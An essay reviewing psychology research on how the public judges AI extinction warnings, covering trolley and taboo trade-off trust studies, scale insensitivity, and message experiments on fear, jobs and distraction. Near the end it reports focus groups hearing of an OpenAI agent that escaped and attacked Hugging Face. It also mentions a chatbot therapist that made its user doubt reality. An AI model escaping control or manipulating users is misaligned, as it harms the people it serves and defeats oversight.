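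Even if people can reduce a risk, someone has to decide when it is low enough. Amodei wrote that careful choices could make the risks "very small" but never zero, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He must therefore have at least a rough limit in mind. Häggström had already criticised an earlier essay by Amodei for suggesting that he was the kind of person who might launch superintelligence without asking everyone else. In September Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would give people time to deliberate. This partly answers the objection about consent, but people can't agree to a risk unless they are told how large it is.

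## Why weighing lives against larger numbers costs a speaker trust

People can object to a calculation about deaths without finding a mistake in it. Some are shocked that anyone would make the calculation at all. Others wonder what the speaker might do to them if the numbers came out differently. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly with stories about hospitals and runaway trolleys. They have also studied how people judge disasters too large to imagine.

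### Putting a price on a child

People refuse even to consider a taboo trade-off, which exchanges something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that a community treats a sacred value as infinitely important, so merely comparing it with money does some damage. A mother who works out a fair price for her son has done something wrong even if she turns down every offer.

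The researchers tested this idea on 228 people with a story about Robert, a hospital manager. Johnny, who is five, needs a liver transplant that would cost the hospital $1 million. Robert could instead spend the money on better equipment and on higher salaries to attract good doctors. Depending on the version, he either saved Johnny or kept the money, and he either decided quickly or took a long time over a difficult choice. In other versions, Robert had one liver and two equally sick boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because it weighs one life against another.

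Participants judged how immoral, foolish, unfair and disgusting the decision was, and the researchers combined the answers into an outrage score from 1 to 7:

| Robert's decision | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny at a cost of $1 million | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Kept the $1 million for other hospital needs | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chose between two sick boys | 4.4 | 3.2 |

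People were angriest when Robert kept the money. They were also angrier when he took a long time to decide to save Johnny than when he decided at once, though Johnny got his liver either way. When Robert had to choose between two boys, people thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

This helps to explain why careful reasoning about deaths can make a speaker less popular. A long paper on how much extinction risk to accept shows that its writer has thought about the question for a long time. Readers who see lives on both sides, as Bostrom did in 2026, should think better of the writer for that effort, but those who think the main benefit of AI is money for the companies will see a taboo trade-off and think worse of the writer for it. This is probably hardest for the chief executives of AI companies, because they make money from a technology that some of them say could kill everyone.

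Some people don't share the taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the 12 libertarians hardly minded. Tetlock (2003) also reported in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Robert could have said that better equipment would save other children. That would have tricked people into accepting a price for Johnny's life, unless it were true and Robert had faced a tragic choice all along.

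### Lending money to someone who would push

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, studied trust using a famous thought experiment. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and Adam is on a footbridge next to a very large stranger. Adam can save the workers only by pushing the stranger onto the tracks, where his body will stop the trolley. American participants read the opinions of two other people. One thought Adam should push, because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other thought he shouldn't, because killing people is just wrong.

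Participants then played a trust game with these people. They could hand over some of a small sum of money, which the experimenters would multiply, and the other person could return a share or keep everything. Handing money over makes sense only if you expect the other person to be fair. With imaginary money, participants gave 63 percent of it to the person who wouldn't push and 40 percent to the one who would. With real money, they gave 59 and 40 percent.

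The researchers changed the story to find out what people were objecting to. Dropping the stranger through a trapdoor, so that nobody had to touch him, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. It disappeared when Adam could switch the trolley to another track, where it would kill one worker. In a later comparison, 70 percent of participants preferred to play with the person who refused to push, but 64 percent preferred the person who would throw the switch. One person dies and five live in both stories, but the worker dies as a side effect, whereas Adam uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley.

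Trust also depended on consent. In another story, enemy troops are about to capture and torture a trapped soldier, and his commander could kill him first. Participants had more trust in people who wanted to do as the soldier asked, whether he begged to die or to live.

Speakers often try to soften a harsh conclusion by saying how painful they found it. Participants thought people who would push a man to his death to save others were more moral if they called the decision very difficult. But participants didn't entrust them with significantly more money, so sounding reluctant may improve a speaker's image more than the audience's trust.

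FORRT's replication database entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one repeat of this research, which confirmed the main result. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) complicated that result. Its 930 participants each played eight trust games with people who had accepted or refused a sacrifice. The participants' own opinions affected their trust much more than the details of the dilemma did. They trusted people who had made the choice they would have made themselves. In a pilot study, participants even trusted someone who would flood a small town to save a larger one more than someone who wouldn't.

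In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, participants who would push the stranger themselves usually had no preference either way. If Bostyn and colleagues are right, an audience of utilitarians will find a speaker who talks calmly about sacrificing lives trustworthy. Someone who spends most of their time among utilitarians could easily misjudge how everyone else will react.

### Harming a few and helping everyone equally

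Pushing the stranger is an example of instrumental harm, which means harming some people as a means to a greater good. Utilitarians also believe in impartial beneficence, which means caring for strangers, including distant or future ones, as much as for those close to oneself. Kahane and colleagues introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) to measure these two attitudes separately. Four of its nine statements are about instrumental harm, such as that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. The other five are about impartial beneficence, such as that one must give up a leg if that is the only way to save another person's life. Someone can easily agree with the statement about the leg and reject the one about harming an innocent person. They also found that people who scored high on impartial beneficence tended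 to be more concerned for others, which gives listeners little reason to distrust them.

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) compared how people react to each attitude in *The costs of being consequentialist*. In one story, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can either pay for mosquito nets in poor countries or get her grandson's car fixed. Across this and a similar story, participants thought a woman who helped strangers rather than her family would be a worse friend and a much less loyal person, but a better president. A second study, with 953 participants, added stories about harming some people to help a larger number. Participants rated people who accepted the harm lower than people who refused it in every role, from friend to president. They again rated those who put strangers before family as worse friends but better presidents, and as no less moral.

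Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*. In late 2020 they surveyed nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders who had taken positions on five pandemic dilemmas. Three involved instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to young people first, whether to consider ending a lockdown despite the deaths this might cause, and whether to make everyone carry a tracking device. The other two, about impartial beneficence, were whether a country should keep its medicines and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them wherever people needed them most.

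On a scale from 1 to 7, leaders who accepted instrumental harm scored 3.35 for trust, and those who rejected it scored 4.95. Leaders who wanted to share supplies with the world scored 4.51, and those who put their own citizens first scored 3.98. Participants also voted for someone to look after a donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could steal some of it. Only 28 percent chose a candidate who accepted instrumental harm, while 60 percent chose one who favoured sharing. Support for the candidates who favoured sharing dropped to about 50 percent once the researchers allowed for the voters' own opinions and backgrounds, so the evidence that accepting instrumental harm lowers trust is stronger than the evidence that impartiality raises it.

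People seem to apply the same attitudes outside the laboratory. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) reports that people's answers to the trolley problem and the Oxford scale predicted what they found acceptable during the pandemic. A real emergency doesn't necessarily make people more willing to sacrifice others. *Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues, 2021) compared older adults' answers from 2014 and 2020, and found less willingness during the pandemic to violate someone's rights for the greater good.

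Longtermists can take some encouragement from the survey of leaders, since most people don't seem to distrust a leader who cares about people in other countries. Caring about future people is also a kind of impartial beneficence. But the foreigners in these dilemmas were already alive and facing the same disease. People may feel much less obliged to someone who might live in a thousand years, or might never exist.

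### Numbers too large to feel

Someone who hears that AI could kill eight billion people doesn't feel eight thousand times worse than someone who hears that a disaster could kill one million. Psychologists call this insensitivity to scale. Compassion may even fade as the number of victims rises, because it is easier to imagine one sick boy than a country full of them. Johnny had a name and an age, unlike the patients who would have benefited from Robert's new equipment.

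In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. To make the scale easier to grasp, they first asked half the participants the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction was 9.5 percent in that group and 20 percent among the other participants.

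Even 9.5 percent is extremely high by the standard of expected value. Suppose someone would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain. They would then be acting to prevent one million deaths. The risk of extinction that leads to the same number of deaths on average is:

1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00012, or 0.012 percent

The median answer was almost 800 times higher. People may reasonably think that society's top priority should be something fairly likely to happen, so the gap doesn't prove they made a mistake. But thinking about a city for a moment cut the figure in half, so many participants can't have been very attached to their first answer.

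The comparison made little difference when Coleman and colleagues asked the two groups to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other causes, including healthcare and education.

In another experiment, some of the 568 participants took a short course in expected value, with exercises about dangers such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most got at least two of the three exercises right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. They gave extinction no more of the resources than people who hadn't taken the course, and the risk had to be about as high before they made it the top priority. But they thought extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5 percent rather than 12.

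Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Both groups leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the experiment with the city, but slightly towards the other causes in the experiment with the course two months later. People's answers also seem to depend on whether alternatives are mentioned. In one survey, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, but when participants in another survey ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

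### When extinction seems uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that the first 99 percent of deaths would matter more to most people than the last 1 percent. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked these participants whether the first 80 percent of deaths or the last 20 percent made the greater difference. Those who chose the last 20 percent considered extinction uniquely bad.

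Some participants read a different version of the question. One was about zebras, and another was about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people and have a long future. The last described that future as free of war, crime and depression, and better than today "in every conceivable way".

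| Version of the question | British adults who considered extinction uniquely bad | American adults who considered extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, and right that he saw things differently from them. So did 86 percent of a small group who had made reducing existential risk their main cause. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the public focuses on the immediate victims and neglects the long-term consequences. The zebra results fit this explanation, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so find it easier to think about the species.

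Neglect doesn't explain everything. Half the British participants still didn't consider extinction uniquely bad after reading the reminder. In a separate American survey, Schubert and colleagues found that the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and was close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better. Someone with those opinions could think about the long term at length and still care most about the people who would die. The version with the very good future got a different answer partly because it described a future without war or sadness, which no campaigner can honestly promise.

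### Bias or good judgement

One explanation for the backlash is that a bias keeps people from seeing how much is at stake. People resent Robert for thinking hard about Johnny even when he saves him. A question about a city, or a few sentences about the future, can greatly change their answers about extinction. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. This sort of bias can lead to more deaths. If $1 million would save ten other children, a hospital that refuses to compare them with Johnny will let ten children die to save one. Officials who know that such comparisons make people angry will probably avoid them or make them in private.

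The other explanation is that people are sensibly protecting themselves. Everett and colleagues (2018) called the preference for people who refuse to sacrifice others "socially rational". Their example is someone who would steal your laptop and sell it to save children's lives. You might admire their concern for children, but you wouldn't leave them alone with your laptop. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same point in *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, an Edge conversation with Molly Crockett. He said that others can't rely on people who judge acts only by their consequences, because they might decide to break the rules in some circumstances.

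Real sacrifices are also much less certain to work than those in the stories. Adam knows that the stranger's body will stop the trolley. If he were only guessing, pushing would kill one person for certain and save five with some probability *p*. He would save more lives than he took, on average, only if:

5*p* > 1

*p* > 0.2

A listener who thinks such plans work one time in ten should therefore oppose pushing, even on purely utilitarian grounds. It can be reasonable to distrust people who propose sacrifices simply because they are often too confident.

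The trolley experiments did not test whether people who would push really are less honest, as Everett and colleagues admitted in 2016. They also cited earlier research that linked such answers to antisocial personality traits, but a tendency among survey participants is weak evidence about any particular philosopher.

Both explanations probably contain some truth. People can misjudge the size of a danger and still be right to distrust the person describing it. Someone who badly underestimates how much worse extinction would be than the loss of a city may still have good reason not to let a stranger decide who should die to prevent it.

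### Who gets the ventilator

Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators for ten young patients and ten old ones, all of whom will die without help. With a ventilator, each young patient has an 80 percent chance of surviving and each old patient has a 30 percent chance. Giving all the ventilators to the young would save eight people on average. A lottery that gave five to each group would save 5.5:

(5 × 0.8) + (5 × 0.3) = 5.5

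In the survey of 22 countries, the leader who wanted to put young people first argued that they had the best chance of recovering and living a long, healthy life. The rival replied that it was "not our place to choose who lives". About 85 percent of voters preferred the rival, a wider margin than in any of the other four dilemmas.

This is surprising given the trolley experiments. A doctor who gives a ventilator to a young patient doesn't use anyone's body to save someone else, so the case is more like switching the trolley to another track than pushing the stranger. Perhaps voters reacted more strongly because they could tell which side they or their parents would be on.

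The charge of bias is fairly convincing here. Because of the shortage, some patients will die under any rule, and the lottery would also leave ten people without a ventilator. Doctors can estimate the chances of survival from earlier patients, so the numbers are much better than a guess.

But voters had some reason to be suspicious of this particular leader. Age is only a rough guide to survival, and a healthy 70-year-old might do better than a very sick 40-year-old. A rule based directly on the chance of survival would save at least as many people without excluding everyone over a certain age. A country could also debate the rule before the shortage and give older people a say, which would be much closer to each patient's consent than a leader's announcement in the middle of an emergency.

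### War as the lesser evil

A campaigner who says that a nuclear war would be preferable to superintelligence, because the war would leave survivors, is asking for much more trust. Most people would accept the comparison itself. In the British sample, 83 percent ranked no catastrophe as best, the loss of 80 percent of humanity second, and extinction as worst. But most of them saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and losing 80 percent than between losing 80 percent and extinction, so a campaigner who sounds relieved about the survivors will seem to have forgotten the dead. Their view of the difference may be partly biased, since the surviving 20 percent would be 1.6 billion people, who matter a great deal even without counting later generations.

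It is harder to blame bias for distrust of someone who would actually choose the war. Nobody has agreed to die in it, and the campaigner can't consult the records of earlier superintelligences as a doctor can consult those of earlier patients. If the war killed four billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive, it would save more of them than it killed only if there were at least a 49 percent chance that it would prevent extinction:

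4 billion ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.49

The campaigner would have to be right both that AI would otherwise kill everyone and that the war would stop it permanently. Counting future lives would greatly lower the required probability of being right, but it would do little to reassure a listener who already suspects the campaigner of caring too little about people alive today.

None of the trust experiments described here involved a speaker warning about AI, so applying them to such warnings takes some guesswork. The survey of pandemic leaders is probably the best guide, since it dealt with real policies in many countries. However, a campaigner lacks those leaders' power to carry out their ideas, so listeners might be more forgiving, or they might worry about what the campaigner's followers will do.

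The findings about extinction need less adjustment. Coleman and colleagues named advanced AI among the possible causes in several of their questions, and Schubert and colleagues didn't specify a cause. However, participants in these studies judged how bad extinction would be or how much society should do about it, not whether to accept a war. Describing a wonderful future made extinction seem worse in the survey, but the same description in an argument for war could easily sound like an excuse.

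The trolley stories may also help explain why the campaigner and the listener misunderstand each other. When Adam throws the switch, everyone who might die is already on the tracks, but the stranger on the footbridge was safe until Adam decided to use him. A campaigner who is sure superintelligence will kill everyone thinks all of humanity is already on the tracks. Listeners who doubt it think they are safe, like the stranger on the bridge, and that the campaigner is considering whether to sacrifice them.

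## Which messages raise concern and which move people to act

Stories about trolleys and hospitals can show whom people trust, but not which warnings about AI work. To find that out, researchers have shown people real or invented messages about AI and measured whether they believe the danger is real, worry about it, support a policy to reduce it, or do something about it themselves. Someone might believe that AI could kill everyone and tell a pollster they favour a safety law, yet hardly ever think about the danger and never write to a politician.

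Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* points to a gap of this kind in a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities. The poll found that 22 percent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI in daily life. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in July 2026 whose participants favoured six AI safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

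### Articles about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, began testing how news coverage affects people's views in December 2022. *Paper summary* describes the group's first study, for which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI and extinction. The average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. When asked to list three events that could cause extinction, about 40 percent added AI or moved it up their list after seeing the coverage.

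The group repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, and added a question about concern. One item was Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* gives these average changes:

| What people read or watched | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in *TIME* | 11 points | 1.3 |
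| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy in *TIME* | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's widely denounced article raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction more than any of the other six items did, and almost three times as much as the other article in *TIME*, but the two *TIME* articles raised concern by the same amount. On the question about possible causes of extinction, 52 percent of the people who saw *The Economist*'s coverage moved AI up their list or added it, compared with 48 percent of Yudkowsky's readers. The test did not show whether readers trusted Yudkowsky or liked his proposal.

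The Observatory suggested that items from trusted outlets work better. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *TIME*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. But trust in the outlet can't explain the difference between the two *TIME* articles, and with only 50 people per item, some of the differences between items are probably due to chance. Neither study had a comparison group that read about something else. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming article can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. One reader of the first study warned that the recruitment website, Prolific, attracts unusually liberal and educated people.

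In a pilot study, Wilson asked 100 Americans directly how a short text had changed their minds. Each read one of four texts: a summary of expert warnings, an explanation of why AI might pursue harmful intermediate goals, an analogy about a child hiring someone to run a company, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. The whole survey took them about three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 81 percent more supportive of regulation.

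The story scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 ("less concerned") to 3 ("much more concerned"), and the explanation of goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With 25 people per text, the difference could easily be chance. The scale also offered three ways to report more concern and only one to report less. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging. The results are better evidence that people will say a text has influenced them than that public opinion is easy to influence. Wilson, who favours building a mass movement, took them as proof of the latter.

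An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 had a much better design. In May 2024 researchers showed about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some read nothing more, while others also read an invented news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The article about benefits made their ratings 0.40 points more positive, and the one about risks made them 0.80 points more negative. The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, and the one about benefits did not lower it.

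Bad news was therefore more persuasive than good news, and it changed beliefs more than it changed support for a policy. But the two articles covered the same everyday subjects, such as jobs and schools, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a warning about extinction. An earlier study by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) did test a one-sentence warning that mentioned the end of humanity. The warning had little effect on support for developing AI, which was 55 percent among people who read it and 58 percent among those who read no argument.

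A single sentence can be more useful for correcting a misconception. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people read short definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in data. Their understanding improved, and the two best definitions made them less inclined to describe AI as conscious. Campaigners might welcome this, since the argument about misaligned AI doesn't require a conscious machine. But describing AI as a tool that finds patterns may also make it sound too harmless to worry about.

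### Fear, hope and something to do

Many campaigners worry that frightening people will make them give up. Johanna tested this on 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three articles, each explaining that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

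| Outcome | What the articles did |
|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is high | Fear raised it most, then the mixed article, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it; hope did best, but not significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most |
| Intention to learn more or talk about the risk | Fear and hope both raised it slightly |

Of those who read the fearful article, 9 percent called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The article also cut the share who called the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect. The hopeful article seems to have increased support for regulation partly by convincing people that regulation would work.

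A computer-generated summary posted below Johanna's write-up of the study credits the hopeful article with "greater support for AI regulation", but the difference between the articles was too small to justify this. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing might explain the results. Johanna called the work "highly imperfect" and said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants funded her work.

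Psychologists have studied fear in persuasion for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. It found that frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and it found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

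In an experiment by Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), university students read either a frightening or a milder booklet about tetanus. The frightening version made students more eager to get vaccinated, but didn't noticeably increase the number who did. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28 percent of them got the vaccine, compared with 3 percent of those who had only read a booklet.

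A student who gets a tetanus shot is safe from tetanus, but a voter who writes to a politician about misaligned AI remains in almost exactly as much danger as before. Campaigners therefore have to convince people both that a policy would work and that their own small contribution to getting it is worth the effort. The Oxford survey measured confidence in the policy, but people who think a law would work can still leave the campaigning to others. This makes Forlini's complaint that the best-known warning of September 2026 didn't tell anyone what to do a serious one, even though fear alone can change what people believe.

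### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, concluded that campaigners should stop trying to mobilise the public with talk of extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant did this 15 times and so saw each message about three times on average:

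15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but according to the paper it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's claim that it came last in every group is therefore an overstatement.

Making participants choose between messages helps distinguish the stronger ones, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to like nearly all of them. However, a message that ranks last may still be effective. If 100 people would sign a petition about jobs and 95 would sign one about extinction, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison and still be worth campaigning on. Participants also never had the chance to sign anything, so the test measured which messages they found compelling rather than what they would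 do.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can shift a theme's average considerably. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A weakness of the jobs theme was that people in focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

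The researchers share the fear of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. But the message test confirmed a strategy they already favoured. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which had by then published a report on AI and "everything we care about" and identified jobs and relationships as promising themes.

### Why extinction might be a hard sell

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

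The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) failed to reproduce one of the theory's main findings across 21 laboratories. Articles about extinction also raised readers' estimates of the danger in both Observatory studies and at Oxford, which we wouldn't expect if readers were pushing the thought away. But these were paid participants who read what the researchers gave them, while people at home can scroll past the headline if they don't want to think about death.

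*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with the theory, because Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that roused the public. They reply that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a good reply, but it supports the explanation about personal relevance rather than the one about death, since it implies that a film about mass death can move people if it feels familiar.

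Personal relevance may also explain the strong results for jobs and children, and the burst of internet searches for "AI suicide" after news reports about teenagers who had killed themselves. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. But a writer can make extinction personal too, as Yudkowsky did by describing a little girl who had lost a tooth. A message that mentions the reader's own children might do better than one about humanity.

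The explanation about exponential growth implies that people would care more if they realised how soon powerful AI might arrive. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea by giving 2,440 American adults forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

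### Whether jobs get people to act

If campaigners should switch to jobs because jobs move people to act, a message about jobs should produce more action than no message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, which either promised that AI and automation would create jobs, warned that they would destroy jobs and make work worse, or took a balanced view and called the future uncertain. A control group read nothing. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they did more than glance at it.

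In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement about lost jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that willingness by about three percentage points.

The researchers then gave participants a link to a real petition on the website Change.org. About 43 percent of all participants had said that they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did:

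0.43 × 11,418 ≈ 4,900 people who said they would sign

0.03 × 11,418 ≈ 340 people who signed

Only about one in 14 of the people who said they would sign did so, although signing takes little effort. Some may have given up because the link came at the end of the survey and led to another website. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about treating any survey answer as a sign of action, including answers to the dissertation's questions about learning more and the message test's question about which slogans are compelling. The researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment doesn't show which message led the most people to sign.

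About two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on the policy opinions of the 2,991 participants who answered further questions. Most of the other experiments measured opinions within minutes of showing people a short text, and their effects may have faded just as quickly. Unlike these experiments, a real campaign can repeat its message for months, but it also faces replies from opponents.

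These results don't show that an extinction warning would have done better, since none of the statements mentioned extinction. Many participants already expected AI to destroy jobs, so the pessimistic statement was often not news to them. An extinction warning would be news to more people, which might make it more powerful or less believable.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

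Other critics want to drop the extinction message because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. As an example of this view, *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In one version of the argument, talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and both distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. The release of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and it probably caused much of the talk about extinction too. Even if the talk did attract money, more investment in AI wouldn't necessarily distract people from its harms.

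In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

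On a five-point scale, the headlines about extinction raised belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third, it rose by less, and the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

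One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the same correction. The third and largest experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. In all groups of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. There is therefore little support for the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs.

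Critics can reply that they were mainly worried about institutions, and an online survey with five headlines can't settle whether that worry is justified. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

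The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but later changed his mind. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he said the worry about distraction had proved wrong both for individuals and for the groups that influence policy. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because he used to hold the opposite view.

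One reader of that post noted that the experiments had tested for distraction in only one direction. Talk about lost jobs might still distract people from the risk of extinction, which would matter a great deal to anyone who followed the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues.

### Combining the messages

Campaigners can combine several themes. The research firm Engagious tested a longer script in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. The script began with current worries such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with specific policies.

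In July the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, the researchers replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agent had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example had made future dangers plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed them as fearmongering.

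This fits the evidence that people respond to things they can picture, and it suggests that extinction is not necessarily too remote to discuss. However, the focus groups provide much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would. The August groups heard a script that differed in other ways too, including an open admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious' summary doesn't include the number of participants or the sponsor, and the focus groups measured reactions rather than action.

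Whether campaigners need to mention catastrophe may depend on how drastic their proposed policy is. In the Oxford study, all three articles increased support for a regulatory agency, but the fearful one increased support for a pause the most. Someone who worries about jobs has good reason to want companies to test their products. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be much more expensive, and it is hard to see why anyone would want one unless they thought superintelligence was extremely dangerous.

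### Would support won on jobs carry over?

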